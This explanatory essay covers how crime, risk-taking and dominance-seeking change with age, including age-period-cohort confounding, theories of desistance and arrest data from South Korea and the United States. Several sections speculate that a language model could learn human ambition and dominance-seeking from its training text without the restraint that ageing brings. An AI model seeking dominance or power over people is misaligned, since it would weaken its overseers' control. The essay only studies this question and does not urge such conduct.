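# How dominance-seeking and risk-taking change with age, and what a language model without a life course would imitate

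## What is said to decline with age, and why the question arises for language models

On average, people commit fewer crimes and take fewer risks as they grow older. Criminologists have known about the decline in crime since Adolphe Quetelet's work in the early nineteenth century. Most readers will know from people around them that someone who gets into fights and drives too fast at 20 usually does neither at 50. American crash records show the same pattern. *Speeding* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, reports that 39% of male drivers aged 15 to 20 in fatal crashes in 2024 were speeding, compared with 34% at ages 21 to 24, 16% at 45 to 54 and 12% at 55 to 64.

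Desistance, the process by which a person stops offending, is common but far from universal, and there may be more exceptions than criminologists once thought. *Contemporary Developments in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development* (Jolliffe, Gaffney and colleagues, 2025) describes 411 boys from a working-class part of South London whom researchers have followed since 1961. Between the ages of 50 and 61, more than 8% of the men still at risk of conviction were convicted, and over half of those convictions were for assault, threats or sex offences.

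The claim that ambition declines with age needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that people mellow in other ways, because several different things might change with age and researchers measure them differently. Offending is the easiest to count, using arrests, convictions or confidential interviews. Criminologists plot it against age to produce the age-crime curve, which classically rises to a peak in the late teens and then falls. Risk preference is a person's willingness to accept a chance of loss for a chance of gain. Psychologists and economists measure it by asking people about themselves, looking at their habits, or having them choose between gambles.

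The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two ways of gaining rank, as *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* explains. Dominance is rank gained by force, threat or coercion, while prestige is rank that others freely give to someone they respect, typically because they hope to learn from that person's skill or knowledge. The two are largely independent, according to the review *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, and both are effective ways to gain rank. A person may also care a great deal about power without having any. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, power values are the importance someone gives to control over people and resources, and achievement values are the importance they give to being seen to succeed.

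There is reason to think that dominance-seeking and risk-taking don't change together. *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023) combined 26 longitudinal samples, with more than 187,000 respondents in 19 countries, and found that self-reported risk-taking declines with age, both in general and in particular domains. Yet *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), which pooled 92 samples, found that people rise in "social dominance", especially between 20 and 40. Despite its name, this trait is a facet of extraversion, closer to self-confidence than to threatening others. Still, the average person seems to become both warier of risk and more self-confident between those ages.

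Even among crimes, the pattern with age varies. Vandalism, robbery and car theft peak early and drop off fast. The encyclopedia article *Age and Crime* cites a count of profitable business crimes that *The New York Times* covered between 1987 and 1990, in which the most common age of the offenders was between forty and fifty. This is weak evidence because it depends on what one newspaper chose to print. But the later peak makes sense, because a 19-year-old is not in a position to fix a company's prices. Someone who gives up street robbery at 25 and takes up fraud at 45 may be just as greedy as before.

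### Ageing, generation and date

If some quantity is lower among 50-year-olds than among 20-year-olds, the difference can have three kinds of explanation. An age effect is due to growing older. A cohort effect is due to being born in a certain generation, with its own schooling, dangers and habits. A period effect is due to conditions at the time of measurement that affect everyone alive then, such as a war or weaker enforcement of cannabis laws.

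The speeding figures come from a cross-sectional study, which compares people of different ages at a single time. The men in their late fifties in those records were also born in the 1960s, so we can't tell from the records whether their age or their generation explains their slower driving. A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, which removes that problem but creates others. If it follows only one generation, everyone in it ages as the calendar advances, so the effects of age can't be separated from those of the historical period. Repeated testing can also change the answers. *Why Are There Different Age Relations in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Comparisons*, which is about mental abilities, points out that people's second performance on a test reflects their experience of taking it the first time.

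An invented example may help. Imagine that surveys in 1990, 2005 and 2020 asked adults whether they enjoy danger, and that these shares said yes:

| Year of birth | 1990 survey | 2005 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 10% (age 35) | 10% (age 50) | 10% (age 65) |
| 1970 | 20% (age 20) | 20% (age 35) | 20% (age 50) |
| 1985 | too young | 30% (age 20) | 30% (age 35) |
| 2000 | not yet born | too young | 40% (age 20) |

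In the table, the share of each generation that enjoys danger stays the same as that generation ages, but it is higher in each generation than in the one before. The last column shows that 40% of 20-year-olds enjoy danger, compared with 10% of 65-year-olds. Someone who saw only that column would probably conclude that people lose the taste for danger as they age, when the difference is between generations.

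The same table could also arise if ageing does make people cautious and generations as such make no difference. This would happen if ageing made every generation 10 points less bold each fifteen years, while changing times made everyone, old and young, 10 points bolder over the same period. The two trends would cancel along the rows and produce exactly the same numbers.

Bell (2020) explains in *Age Period Cohort analysis* that a person's age is the year minus the birth year, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Let A, P and C be the steady yearly effects of age, period and cohort. If some set of values fits the data, then A + v, P − v and C + v fit equally well for any number v. In units of 10 points per fifteen years, the first story about the table has A = 0, P = 0 and C = 1. Setting v to −1 gives the second story, with A = −1, P = 1 and C = 0. More data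 will not show which story is right. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* stresses that the problem remains in longitudinal studies of several generations, and would remain even if researchers observed the entire population.

This ambiguity affects only straight-line trends. Data can therefore establish a bend, such as the peak of the age-crime curve in the late teens, but any estimate of how steeply crime falls with age after that peak depends on an assumption. Some assumptions are much harder to believe than others. Suppose everyone in a population calms down between 20 and 50, while each new group of 20-year-olds is as unruly as the last. A sceptic who denies that ageing has any effect must then claim that changing times have calmed everyone, and that each generation starts out wilder than the one before by exactly enough to hide this. That could be true, but the sceptic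 would need to argue for it.

Large generational differences do exist, however. The sociologist Robert Sampson has studied more than 1,000 Chicagoans from several birth cohorts. In the Harvard Gazette interview *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026), he reports that at age 20 the oldest cohort, born in the early to mid-1980s, had twice the arrest rate of the youngest, born in the mid-1990s. Race, family structure and poverty did not explain the gap. Policing may explain part of it, since drug arrests in Chicago fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021 while drug use stayed flat. But gun use also differed by about two to one, which is harder to attribute to policing. Because the older cohort was arrested more at the same age, comparing all the cohorts in a single year would make the fall with age look smaller than it was, though in other cases cohort differences can be mistaken for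 an effect of ageing.

Period effects have had the least attention of the three. Roemer, Bonner and colleagues say in *Beyond age and generations* that personality studies have hardly examined them.

### What a language model learns, and from whom

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the program predict how a document continues from its opening, then adjust the numbers to make the real continuation slightly more likely. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train models that are small by current standards. The text includes books, news, computer code and arguments on web forums, written by adults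 of every age and many teenagers. A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it will continue whatever text it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model at the AI company Anthropic, a short story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a senior post. He has been seeking the same post for months, and writes her a lukewarm reference. Ambition of this sort is common in the training text, and predicting the text well requires capturing some of how ambitious people act.

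Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on conversations between a user and an assistant, using examples, ratings and rewards to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. Developers also use it to deliberately shape the assistant's manner and values, which could easily make the model more cautious or more deferential than pretraining alone would have.

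A persona is the character, with its traits and values, that a model's output expresses. Minder and colleagues define a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's texts, such as traits, values and style. Someone who is formal at work and casual with friends can still have a single persona if their values stay the same. Marks and colleagues hold that a model learns a large repertoire of such characters by predicting text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. They are unsure how complete this account is, but if it is even roughly right, it makes sense to ask what sort of person the Assistant resembles, including what age.

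### Why the answer matters, and three hypotheses

If ageing helps restrain ambitious people, human societies have had a safeguard that nobody had to design, because reckless young commanders become more careful, or at least less energetic, as they grow old. A language model has no life course. Its weights stay the same until somebody retrains it, so running for a year does not age it as a year ages a person. A model that learned ambition from human text might therefore have ambition without the restraint that ageing may bring. It might equally have been cautious from the start, because older writers also left plenty of text to learn from, or it might have learned neither ambition nor caution.

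Three hypotheses correspond to these possibilities, and they concern what a model does when no age is mentioned. An assigned age is one given to the model in its instructions, such as "you are in your 50s", and a model could imitate an assigned age well under any of the three hypotheses. The default case can be summarized by the implied age, which is the human or assigned age whose average answer is closest to the answer the model gives when no age is stated. The implied age is easy to compute, but it can be over-interpreted because every answer has a nearest age, even when the match is poor. Its meaning depends on how close the match is and whether different questions give similar implied ages.

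The fixed-age hypothesis is that a model imitates the disposition of people of one age. If so, its answers on risk, power and rank should all be close to those of, say, 35-year-olds. Answers that match widely different ages on different measures, such as 25 for power values and 65 for risk, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

The mixture hypothesis is that a model imitates the dispositions of several ages, either by switching among them or by blending them. On a single measure, a blend can look like a fixed age. Suppose that 60% of people accept a certain gamble at age 20, 40% at 40 and 20% at 60. A model that is half 20-year-old and half 60-year-old will accept it 40% of the time, just like a 40-year-old. Suppose also that a second measure falls from 50% at age 20 to 10% at 40 and 6% at 60. The same blend scores 28% on it, which matches a 31-year-old if the decline between 20 and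 40 is steady. Comparing measures whose age curves differ in shape can therefore reveal a blend. It would count against the hypothesis if no single set of weights on different ages reproduced the model's answers across measures, or if one age alone reproduced them equally well.

The no-age hypothesis is that a model has no age-typical disposition. Post-training may have fixed its answers on risk for reasons of product safety and its answers on power for reasons of tact, neither of which has anything to do with how people change. The hypothesis would be weakened if one age, or one set of weights, fit the model's answers on some measures and correctly predicted its answers on others.

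Existing accounts of the Assistant do not settle which of these to expect. Minder and colleagues describe it as an assembly of fragments from many speakers, which sounds like a mixture. *Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that it resembles some kinds of people more than others. Researchers further trained models on short stories about human characters with odd habits or distinctive moral beliefs. The Assistant adopted these traits more often from characters with ties to elite universities such as Yale than from otherwise identical characters at less famous ones such as Middle Tennessee State, although the university played no part in the plot. The Assistant could presumably also resemble people of one age more than another, but this is a guess, because the experiment was about universities.

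A close match between a model's answers and those of one age group would still not show what the model had absorbed, because the ambiguity in the table applies to models too. People who were 50 in a 2020 survey were born in 1970. A model whose answers agree with theirs may have absorbed the caution of middle age or the outlook of their generation, which they perhaps already had at 20.

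## Theories of why people would grow less competitive and more cautious

If growing older does calm people down, evolutionary psychologists would attribute it to changes in how much people gain from competing for mates, and sociologists to marriage and work. Some other psychologists point to having less time left to live, and others to practice at being an adult. Any of these could explain why the typical 50-year-old gets into fewer fights than the typical 20-year-old. Their predictions differ for less typical people, such as a man who never has children or a young woman who expects to die soon, so studying such people can help test the theories.

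### Competing for mates

Wilson and Daly (1985), in *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence*, called young men's readiness to fight and take risks "young male syndrome". They explain it by sexual selection, which is evolution through differences in mating success. In the human past, some men had many children and others had none, while women varied less in how many they had, so men had more to gain by beating their rivals. Wilson and Daly predict that dangerous competition will be most common in the sex and age group that faced the fiercest reproductive competition during human evolution, and in individuals whose circumstances suggest they will not reproduce.

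*Foundations of the Crazy Bastard Hypothesis* (Fessler, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2014) explains why young men in particular would compete for rank with the argument that humans live a long time, so a man who wins high rank early can benefit from it for decades. The argument comes from life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide their time and energy between growing, mating and caring for young.

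An example with invented numbers shows why fighting for rank can benefit one man and not another. A 20-year-old man of low rank has 30 reproductive years left and can expect 0.05 children a year, or 1.5 in all. A man of high rank can expect 0.2 a year, or 6 over the same period. If the low-ranking man fights for high rank, he has an even chance of winning it, and otherwise he dies. Fighting therefore gives him 3 children on average, twice what he can expect if he doesn't fight. A man of the same age who already expects 0.15 children a year would have 4.5 without fighting, so he does better to avoid the fight, which would lower his average to 3.

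Fighting doubles the number of further children the low-ranking man can expect, however many years he has left. At 40, with 10 years left, he can expect 0.5 if he stays out and 1 if he fights. But fighting can become the worse choice if he already has children who depend on him. Suppose he has three, and each would have an even chance of dying without him. He would lose an average of 1.5 children if he died, so the even chance of dying in the fight means an average loss of 0.75. Subtracting that from the 1 child he could expect by fighting at 40 leaves 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 he could expect by staying out. A 20-year-old with three such children should still fight, because he has 30 years in which to use his rank and can expect 2.25 children after subtracting the same loss, compared with 1.5 if he stays out.

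Let p be a man's chance of winning a fight, n the reproductive years he has left, b and B the number of children he would have per year at low and high rank, and K the number of existing children he would expect to lose if he died. Fighting increases his expected number of surviving children when n(pB − b) > (1 − p)K. Poor present prospects (low b) and few dependent children (low K) always make fighting more worthwhile. Having many reproductive years left does so only if pB is larger than b.

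Kanazawa and Still, in *Why Men Commit Crimes (and Why They Desist)*, explain the age-crime curve by the effect of having dependent children. They argue that the benefits of violence and theft rise sharply at puberty and stay high for most of a man's life, while the drawbacks are small until his first child is born and then grow steeply. Subtracting the drawbacks from the benefits gives a curve that peaks between puberty and fatherhood. On this theory, men come to want to settle down because natural selection has shaped their desires to follow this curve, not because they calculate it themselves.

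The two curves are hypothetical, and the theory has trouble explaining when offending declines. Men in rich countries now usually become fathers around 30, roughly a decade after the classic peak in offending. If the birth of a child calms men, childless men of 28 should be about as violent as they were at 19. Kanazawa and Still reply that nobody is descended from the men who never found a mate, so men today would not have inherited a tendency to compete all their lives. This isn't a good argument, because a man who kept competing and had his first child at 45 would have left descendants too.

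In American homicide records for 1996, 86.3% of the victims of killers aged 15 to 19 were male, compared with 51.4% for killers aged 65 to 69. We would expect this drop if young men kill rivals over status, while men of any age may kill women out of jealousy. But older men also spend more time at home and less among young male strangers, which could produce the same drop without any change in motive.

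The theory also needs to explain why the men who fight are often the ones who drive too fast. Fessler and colleagues suggest that visible recklessness advertises that a man would be a frightening enemy and a useful ally, because he doesn't care about getting hurt. In their experiments in two very different societies, people imagined a physically reckless man as larger, stronger and more violent than a cautious one. This probably doesn't reflect a real link between size and boldness, because taller men in a separate sample of 853 American adults did not report taking more risks. If Fessler and colleagues are right, physical risk-taking is partly a way of seeking dominance, and the two should decline together with age, though private gambles such as putting savings into shares need not.

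### Why older animals might fight harder

Biologists who model animal fights have mostly predicted the opposite, that animals become more willing to fight as they age. *Life history of aggression* (Baxter and Dukas, 2017) describes two models in which young males should be less willing to fight than old males, because they have more future offspring to lose if an injury stops them from breeding.

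The same reasoning can lead to both predictions, as the same invented men illustrate. Suppose the winner gets a single advantage worth 0.6 children, and his rank stays as it was. The low-ranking 20-year-old expects 1.5 children if he stays out and 1.05 if he fights. The 40-year-old, leaving aside any existing children, expects 0.5 if he stays out and 0.55 if he fights. Now only the older man gains by fighting. The prediction depends on how long the prize lasts. If it lasts for the rest of the winner's life, it is worth most to the young, but if he uses it up at once, the old have less to lose by fighting for it.

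Grafen's *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (1987) raises another difficulty for the young male syndrome. When animals need a territory to breed and vacant territories are rare, an animal without one has almost no prospect of offspring. It therefore has little to lose, even in a fight that will probably kill it. Grafen calls this the "desperado effect". The effect does not apply to an animal that loses only because it is young. That animal will beat younger ones when it is older, so its best policy may be to wait. By the same reasoning, a young man is a desperado only if waiting would not help him. The argument fits Wilson and Daly's prediction about men headed for reproductive failure better than their prediction about young men in general.

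The effect of age on competition varies between species, and even between populations of the same species. Males of the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* contest mating territories, and *Sexual selection constrained by life history in a butterfly* reports that they persist longer and accept more risk of injury as they age, even with previous fights and ownership of the territory held constant. *Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* predicted that older males would be more aggressive, but found no effect of age on how males fought or who won. Male chamois, a kind of goat-antelope, can lose as much as 28% of their body mass in a mating season. According to *Contrasting Life Histories in Neighbouring Populations of a Large Mammal*, their mating effort declined after their prime at two sites, while old males at a third seemed to put all their remaining energy into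 mating.

Baxter and Dukas conclude from earlier reviews that fighting tends to increase with age across a variety of species, with many exceptions, of which humans are one of the best studied. They also cite a model in which the young should fight more, but only if the ability to win falls steeply with age and the prize is fairly small. Human fighting may meet the first condition, but the second is hard to reconcile with Wilson and Daly's account, in which high rank is a very large prize. Evolutionary reasoning can therefore account for bold young men, but it would have accounted for bold old men almost as easily. A firm prediction would require independent evidence of how long high rank lasted in ancestral societies.

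### Marriage, work and other ties

The criminologists Robert Sampson and John Laub explain desistance from crime through informal social control, the restraint that comes from family, employers and friends rather than police and courts. A young man who marries or finds steady work has something to lose if he is arrested. His wife notices when he stays out until three in the morning, and he sees less of the friends he used to get into trouble with. In time he may come to think of himself as a family man. The effect depends on the strength of the tie, so an unhappy marriage or a job he despises should do little to keep him from crime.

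According to this theory, age matters mainly because such ties tend to come with adulthood. Adults who never form them should calm down much less, and those who lose them should become more likely to offend again, even at 45. The theory would be wrong if people without ties stopped offending just as early as people with them, or if people usually stopped before the ties formed. Sampson and Laub's own data on delinquent boys in Massachusetts, which Kanazawa and Still cite, linked strong marriages to an end to offending, but men who are already settling down may be more likely to marry well.

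The criminologists Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson object that the age-crime curve has the same shape in all societies and periods. If so, Kanazawa and Still argue, nothing that differs between societies can explain it. This objection is not decisive, because most societies expect young adults to marry and work, and these ties could produce a similar curve almost everywhere. The informal-control account also has the advantage of applying to women, whose offending falls with age too. Kanazawa and Still admit that their own theory cannot explain women's crime.

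### A shorter future

According to the psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory, people's goals depend on how much time they think they have left, rather than on age itself. Someone who expects to live for decades has reason to acquire things that will be useful later, such as skills, contacts and a reputation, even if acquiring them is unpleasant. Someone who expects little time will prefer what is emotionally meaningful now, typically the company of a few close people. A 25-year-old with a terminal illness should therefore have the priorities of an old person, and a 75-year-old who learned that she had another forty years should become ambitious again. The theory would be wrong if changing people's sense of the time ahead did not change their goals.

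El Khawli, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Suppress to get along*, applied this and related theories to 291 Dutch workers, who filled in short questionnaires three times a day for 15 working days. Older workers were less oriented towards growth, meaning they put less effort into reaching higher levels of functioning. Through this they had weaker status motives, defined as wanting to get ahead and be esteemed, which is closer to prestige than to dominance. But they also had a weaker wish to get along with colleagues. That need not contradict Carstensen, because older people may find their meaningful relationships outside work, but it means the theory can easily explain either result. The study was cross-sectional, so cohort effects may explain part of the result.

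A short future does not obviously make people careful. Daly and Wilson (2003), in *Why are homicide rates so variable between times and places?*, compared 77 Chicago neighbourhoods and found far more homicide where men's life expectancy was low. The correlation was −0.88, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, and life expectancy still predicted homicide when it was calculated without deaths from homicide. They argue that people who may not live to enjoy the future have good reason to value the present more. Poverty could shorten lives and cause violence without anyone thinking about how long they will live, so this is not strong evidence about time horizons. Still, it shows a gap in Carstensen's theory as an explanation of caution, because a shorter future gives people a good reason to stop building a career but, if anything, less to lose by taking risks.

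### Growing into adult roles

Personality psychologists have proposed a "maturity principle", under which people become more agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and socially dominant as they age (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024, *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*). Maturity here means being able to function in society and contribute to it. The proposed cause is investment in social roles. A new parent or manager has to be reliable and keep their temper, and after years of practice these habits become part of their personality.

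This resembles informal social control, but the two accounts imply different outcomes when a role ends. In the simplest form of Sampson and Laub's account, a husband behaves well because he has a marriage to lose, so a divorce should undo much of the effect. If his personality has matured, he should stay conscientious after the divorce. The maturity account would be hard to defend if people who took on adult roles early matured no sooner than others, or if those who never took them on matured just as much.

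The maturity principle also makes a different prediction about ambition. It predicts the rise in social dominance, meaning assertiveness, that longitudinal studies have found between the ages of 20 and 40. Smallenbroek and Stanciu add that agreeable people tend to care less about power, while conscientious people tend to care more about achievement. Maturing people should therefore lose some of their desire to control others but still want to succeed. A calm, reliable and assertive 45-year-old may well be better at gaining high office than a hot-headed 20-year-old. Smallenbroek and Stanciu could not test the prediction about power in their sample of 10,860 Dutch adults, because the questionnaire yielded no measure of power values.

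### Chimpanzees as a test

Chimpanzees don't marry, hold jobs or plan for retirement, so if they also become more cautious as they grow up, human institutions cannot be necessary for the change. In *Distinct Developmental Trajectories for Risky and Impulsive Decision-Making in Chimpanzees*, Rosati, Emery Thompson and colleagues (2023) tested 21 males and 19 females, aged 6 to 25, at a sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. In each of 20 trials, a chimpanzee chose between three peanuts, which chimpanzees like moderately, and a hidden item that was equally likely to be a slice of banana, which they love, or a slice of cucumber, which they don't care for.

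Chimpanzees under 15 gambled on 56% of trials and adults on 37%. With only 40 animals, the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), though the result was clearer when the analysis used exact ages (p = 0.017). The young chimpanzees were not more impatient in general. When offered one slice of banana now or three after a minute, they waited on 68% of trials and adults on 63%, not a reliable difference, although the young complained more while waiting.

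So something other than human culture can probably reduce risk-taking between adolescence and early adulthood. The cause could be the evolved schedule that Wilson and Daly describe, or simply the maturing of the brain. Testosterone was higher in the older animals, so a fall in testosterone does not explain the change. The chimpanzee study compared animals of different ages and included none over 25, so it leaves the human decline from 30 to 60 unexplained. It also does not show that chimpanzees lose interest in rank. Rosati and colleagues cite field research in which growing chimpanzees play less and become more aggressive, so they may well become more cautious about food and more competitive with rivals over the same years.

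### A being without a life course

A being with no body, descendants, career or expected death lacks nearly all the causes these theories propose for people becoming less competitive and more cautious. The theories are about people and other animals, so the predictions below are extrapolations. They apply to a being that starts with some human ambition and has to change through its own experience, not to one that was cautious from the start.

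| Theory | What changes people or animals | Prediction for such a being |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for mates | Children to protect and fewer years in which to use high rank | No evolved reason to compete, but nothing to switch off a competitive drive copied from people |
| Less future to protect | Fewer future offspring to lose, which makes the old bolder | No change with time, because it has no offspring to gain or lose |
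| Informal social control | Spouses, jobs and other ties they could lose | No calming unless something else, such as supervision, takes the place of these ties |
| Time horizon | A sense that little time is left | Lasting interest in goals that pay off later, including status |
| Maturity through roles | Years of practice at adult roles | Neither calmer nor more assertive, unless it has a lasting role and can change through it |

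## Arrest records and the age-crime curve

Much of the theorising about why people calm down starts from the age-crime curve, which shows a year's arrests per 100,000 people of each age. If it showed raw counts, an age group could top the graph just by being large. Sawyer (2019), of the Prison Policy Initiative, calculated arrest rates for 2018 from FBI arrest counts and census estimates. The rate for violent offences rose sharply from ages 10 to 14, peaked at 300 per 100,000 at ages 20 to 24, and then declined steadily.

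Criminologists who compare places with different amounts of crime often convert each age group's arrest rate into a share, which is its percentage of the sum of all the groups' rates. Shares make it easy to compare the shapes of age-crime curves, but they hide changes in the level of crime. If teenagers halve their offending and adults offend as much as before, the adults' share rises, and someone who sees only the shares may think that adults are committing more crime.

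### What arrests miss

Police never hear of most teenage crime. *Social Disadvantage and Crime* describes a study in which English teenagers reported how often they had committed each of nine offences, such as shoplifting, assault and burglary, between the ages of 12 and 16. About 70% admitted to at least one, though usually only one or two. The share who offended peaked at 14. Arrest records have traditionally put the peak at about 17, according to *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior* (Moffitt, 1993). Arrest records therefore make offending appear to start later than it does.

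Arrests and convictions also depend on what the authorities do. *Rethinking one of criminology's 'brute facts'* (Matthews and Minton, 2017) treats Scottish convictions as a record of official reactions to offending rather than of offending itself. Convictions of Scots in their mid-twenties to early forties rose between 2001 and 2006, when public debate about crime was at its most punitive, and young people's convictions fell quickly after 2007, when youth justice became more lenient. These trends may reflect changes in prosecutors' behaviour as much as in offenders'. *Who Gets Arrested in America* (Council on Criminal Justice, 2025) reports that the US arrest rate for drug offences roughly halved between 2019 and 2024 among both adults and juveniles. As in Chicago, drug use may not have fallen nearly as much.

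Some of the fall in arrests after 40 could occur because offenders drop out of the records without losing the inclination to offend. Moffitt (2018), in *Male antisocial behaviour in adolescence and beyond*, points out that the most persistent offenders often go to prison, become seriously ill or die early.

### Whether the curve has the same shape everywhere

In 1983, Hirschi and Gottfredson claimed that the age-crime curve has the same shape everywhere, with a peak in adolescence. Lu (2024) recounts in *Examining the stability and change in age-crime relation in South Korea, 1980–2019* that they called this a "brute fact" and held that no known sociological variable could explain it. They concluded that age reduces crime directly, presumably through biological maturation. Greenberg (1985), in *Age, Crime, and Social Explanation*, accused them of flawed logic and of misstating the evidence.

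Part of the dispute was over what it means for the age-crime curve to stay the same. According to Matthews and Minton, even Hirschi and Gottfredson accepted that the curve's details had changed over time, but they did not think the changes meant anything. *Constancy and Change in the U.S. Age Distribution of Crime* (1992) separated two claims. Parametric invariance means that every curve has the same characteristics, including its peak and spread. Invariance of mathematical form means only that one family of functions fits all the curves, with different parameters for different years and offences.

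One such family is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. If m is the median age of arrest and s measures the spread, the curve peaks at m × exp(−s²). When s = 0.5, arrests peak at about 19 if the median is 25, and at about 27 if it is 35. Two places can therefore have arrest curves of the same form even though crime follows a clearly different course with age in each.

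*Constancy and Change in the U.S. Age Distribution of Crime* fitted the lognormal and a similar family, the gamma, to American arrests for serious offences from 1952 to 1987. The parameters varied, so the stronger claim, that they stay constant, failed. Both families fitted well, which supports the weaker claim that the curve keeps the same general form. This does little for Hirschi and Gottfredson's argument, because a function with two adjustable parameters can fit almost any curve with a single peak and a longer tail on the right. Sociologists still have much to explain if social conditions determine whether the peak comes at 19 or at 27.

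### Later peaks in Asia

Hirschi and Gottfredson's evidence came mostly from the United States and a few other Western countries. In *Age and its relation to crime in Taiwan and the United States*, Steffensmeier, Zhong and Lu (2017) found that Taiwan's curves departed widely from the expected adolescent peak. In *Age–crime relation in India*, Steffensmeier, Lu and Kumar (2019) found that India's curves did too and looked much like Taiwan's.

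Lu's South Korean figures cover four decades of arrests of people aged 15 to 54. These age groups had the highest arrest rates:

| Offence | 1980–84 | 2000–04 | 2010–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and robbery | 15–19 | 15–19 | 15–19 |
| Homicide | 25–29 | 45–49 | 45–49 |
| Assault | 35–39 | 45–49 | 45–49 |
| Fraud | 35–39 | 45–49 | 45–49 |

Only theft and robbery follow the pattern Hirschi and Gottfredson described. Most teenage theft in South Korea is petty, such as taking a phone or a bicycle.

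These figures compare age groups at a single time, so the late peaks could belong to one unusually violent generation. Lu's homicide figures let us follow a generation as it ages. Koreans born around 1965 had 2.0 homicide arrests per 100,000 a year in their late teens, 3.4 in their late twenties, 3.9 in their late thirties and 4.0 in their late forties, then 3.2 in their early fifties. Meanwhile, the rate for Koreans in their late teens fell from 2.0 in 1980–84 to 0.9 in 2010–14. A sceptic who denied that homicide rises with age in South Korea would again have to suppose that period and cohort trends happened to offset each other.

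Lu also estimated an average age curve with period and cohort effects held constant. On this curve, arrests for assault were 61% below the overall average at ages 15 to 19 and 44% above it at 40 to 44. The model separates age, period and cohort by convention. Its cohort effect includes only what remains after the average effects of age and period, so any steady change between generations is counted under age and period instead. The estimate therefore adds less to the raw figures than it might seem to.

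Police leniency towards teenagers is another possible explanation, but a weak one. When Lu left out everyone under 20, arrests for homicide, assault and fraud still rose well past young adulthood. Police are also unlikely to overlook a killing because the killer is 17. And if they were lenient towards teenagers in general, it would be odd for them to still arrest teenage shoplifters.

In Research Outreach's *Social context shapes age-crime distributions* (2021), the researchers attribute the Korean and Taiwanese curves to closer family supervision of teenagers, whose main task is to do well at school, and to mounting economic hardship among some Korean adults. Their explanation draws partly on interviews with police officers and criminologists in these countries. It is plausible, but they have not yet shown that differences in supervision predict differences in the curve across many countries.

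South Korea does not seem to be an exception. *International and Historical Variation in the Age-Crime Curve* (2025) reviewed evidence from many societies and found that outside the United States, crime usually peaks after adolescence and is spread across adult life. In most places, far fewer than half of teenagers break the law. In *Gender variation in the age-crime relation in cross-national context*, Lu and Schwartz report that men and women have similar curves within Taiwan and within the United States, although the curves differ between the two countries. This is a problem for the young male syndrome as an explanation of when crime peaks, because young women are not thought to compete in the same way.

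Lu argues that if age affected crime only through biology, the curve should be the same in every country. The differences between countries count against Hirschi and Gottfredson's original claim, but biology could still matter. Teenagers everywhere might have the same urge to break rules, with Korean parents and schools restraining most of it. That would explain why so few Korean teenagers commit assault, but not why 45-year-old Koreans commit more assaults than 25-year-olds, whose parents no longer supervise them.

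### The American peak moves into adulthood

The classic curve has changed in the United States as well. Arrest rates for American males used to peak at around 18. By 2019 the peak had moved to 27, according to *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* (2024). *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* (2025) put the peak for arrests overall at 32 in 2024.

Police in the United States now arrest far fewer teenagers, which can make it look as if Americans grow more criminal through their twenties. The Council on Criminal Justice calculates that arrests of juveniles aged 10 to 17 fell from 16,700 per 100,000 in 1996 to 2,891 in 2024. The adult rate also fell, from a peak of 13,600 in 1989 to 5,301. The juvenile rate was once higher than the adult rate and is now little more than half of it. Arrests for violent crime also fell most among the young. *Minor Role IV* (Butts and Moreno,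 2025) reports that between 1995 and 2024 they fell by 67% among under-18s, 58% among people aged 18 to 24, and 21% among those aged 25 and over.

A fall in arrests among young people can move the peak of the age-crime curve to a later age even if no one becomes more violent with age. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) analysed arrests for violent felonies, which state reforms had not targeted and over which police have less discretion. Californians born between 1982 and 1986 had 1,455 such arrests per 100,000 a year at ages 18 to 22, 1,167 five years later and 957 five years after that. Those born between 1997 and 2001 had only 840 at ages 18 to 22. Comparing the older group at about 30 with the younger group at about 20 makes violence seem to rise with age, even though the older group's arrest rate had fallen by about a third in ten years.

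The Californian rate for ages 18 to 22 halved in 25 years, from 1,712 in 1994, while the rate for people in their late thirties and older rose. By 2018, 18-year-olds had a lower rate than adults aged 18 to 52 as a whole, which PPIC had never seen before in its data. After adjusting for age and period, PPIC estimates that Californians born in 1993 or later offend 20 to 25% less than earlier generations did. It found no comparable difference among people born from the 1960s to the 1980s.

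*The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* makes this argument for the country as a whole. Fewer teenagers now offend, but for most offences members of recent generations still offend less once they are out of their teens. Each generation still follows the classic curve, at a lower level than before. The paper attributes the later peaks for burglary and ordinary theft to these differences between generations. Murder, robbery, rape and car theft still peak near their historical ages. Aggravated assault (an assault that is especially serious or involves a weapon) peaks later than it used to, but the evidence that generational differences explain this is ambiguous.

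California gives some reason for caution about this reply. People there who were 18 to 22 in 2014 had slightly more violent felony arrests five years later, at an age when arrests should have been falling. PPIC attributes this to a general increase in violence, since the rate for all adults up to 52 rose by 7% in those five years. That may well be right, but age and period effects are hard to separate here, and it will take another decade to see whether this generation's arrests fall as those of earlier generations did.

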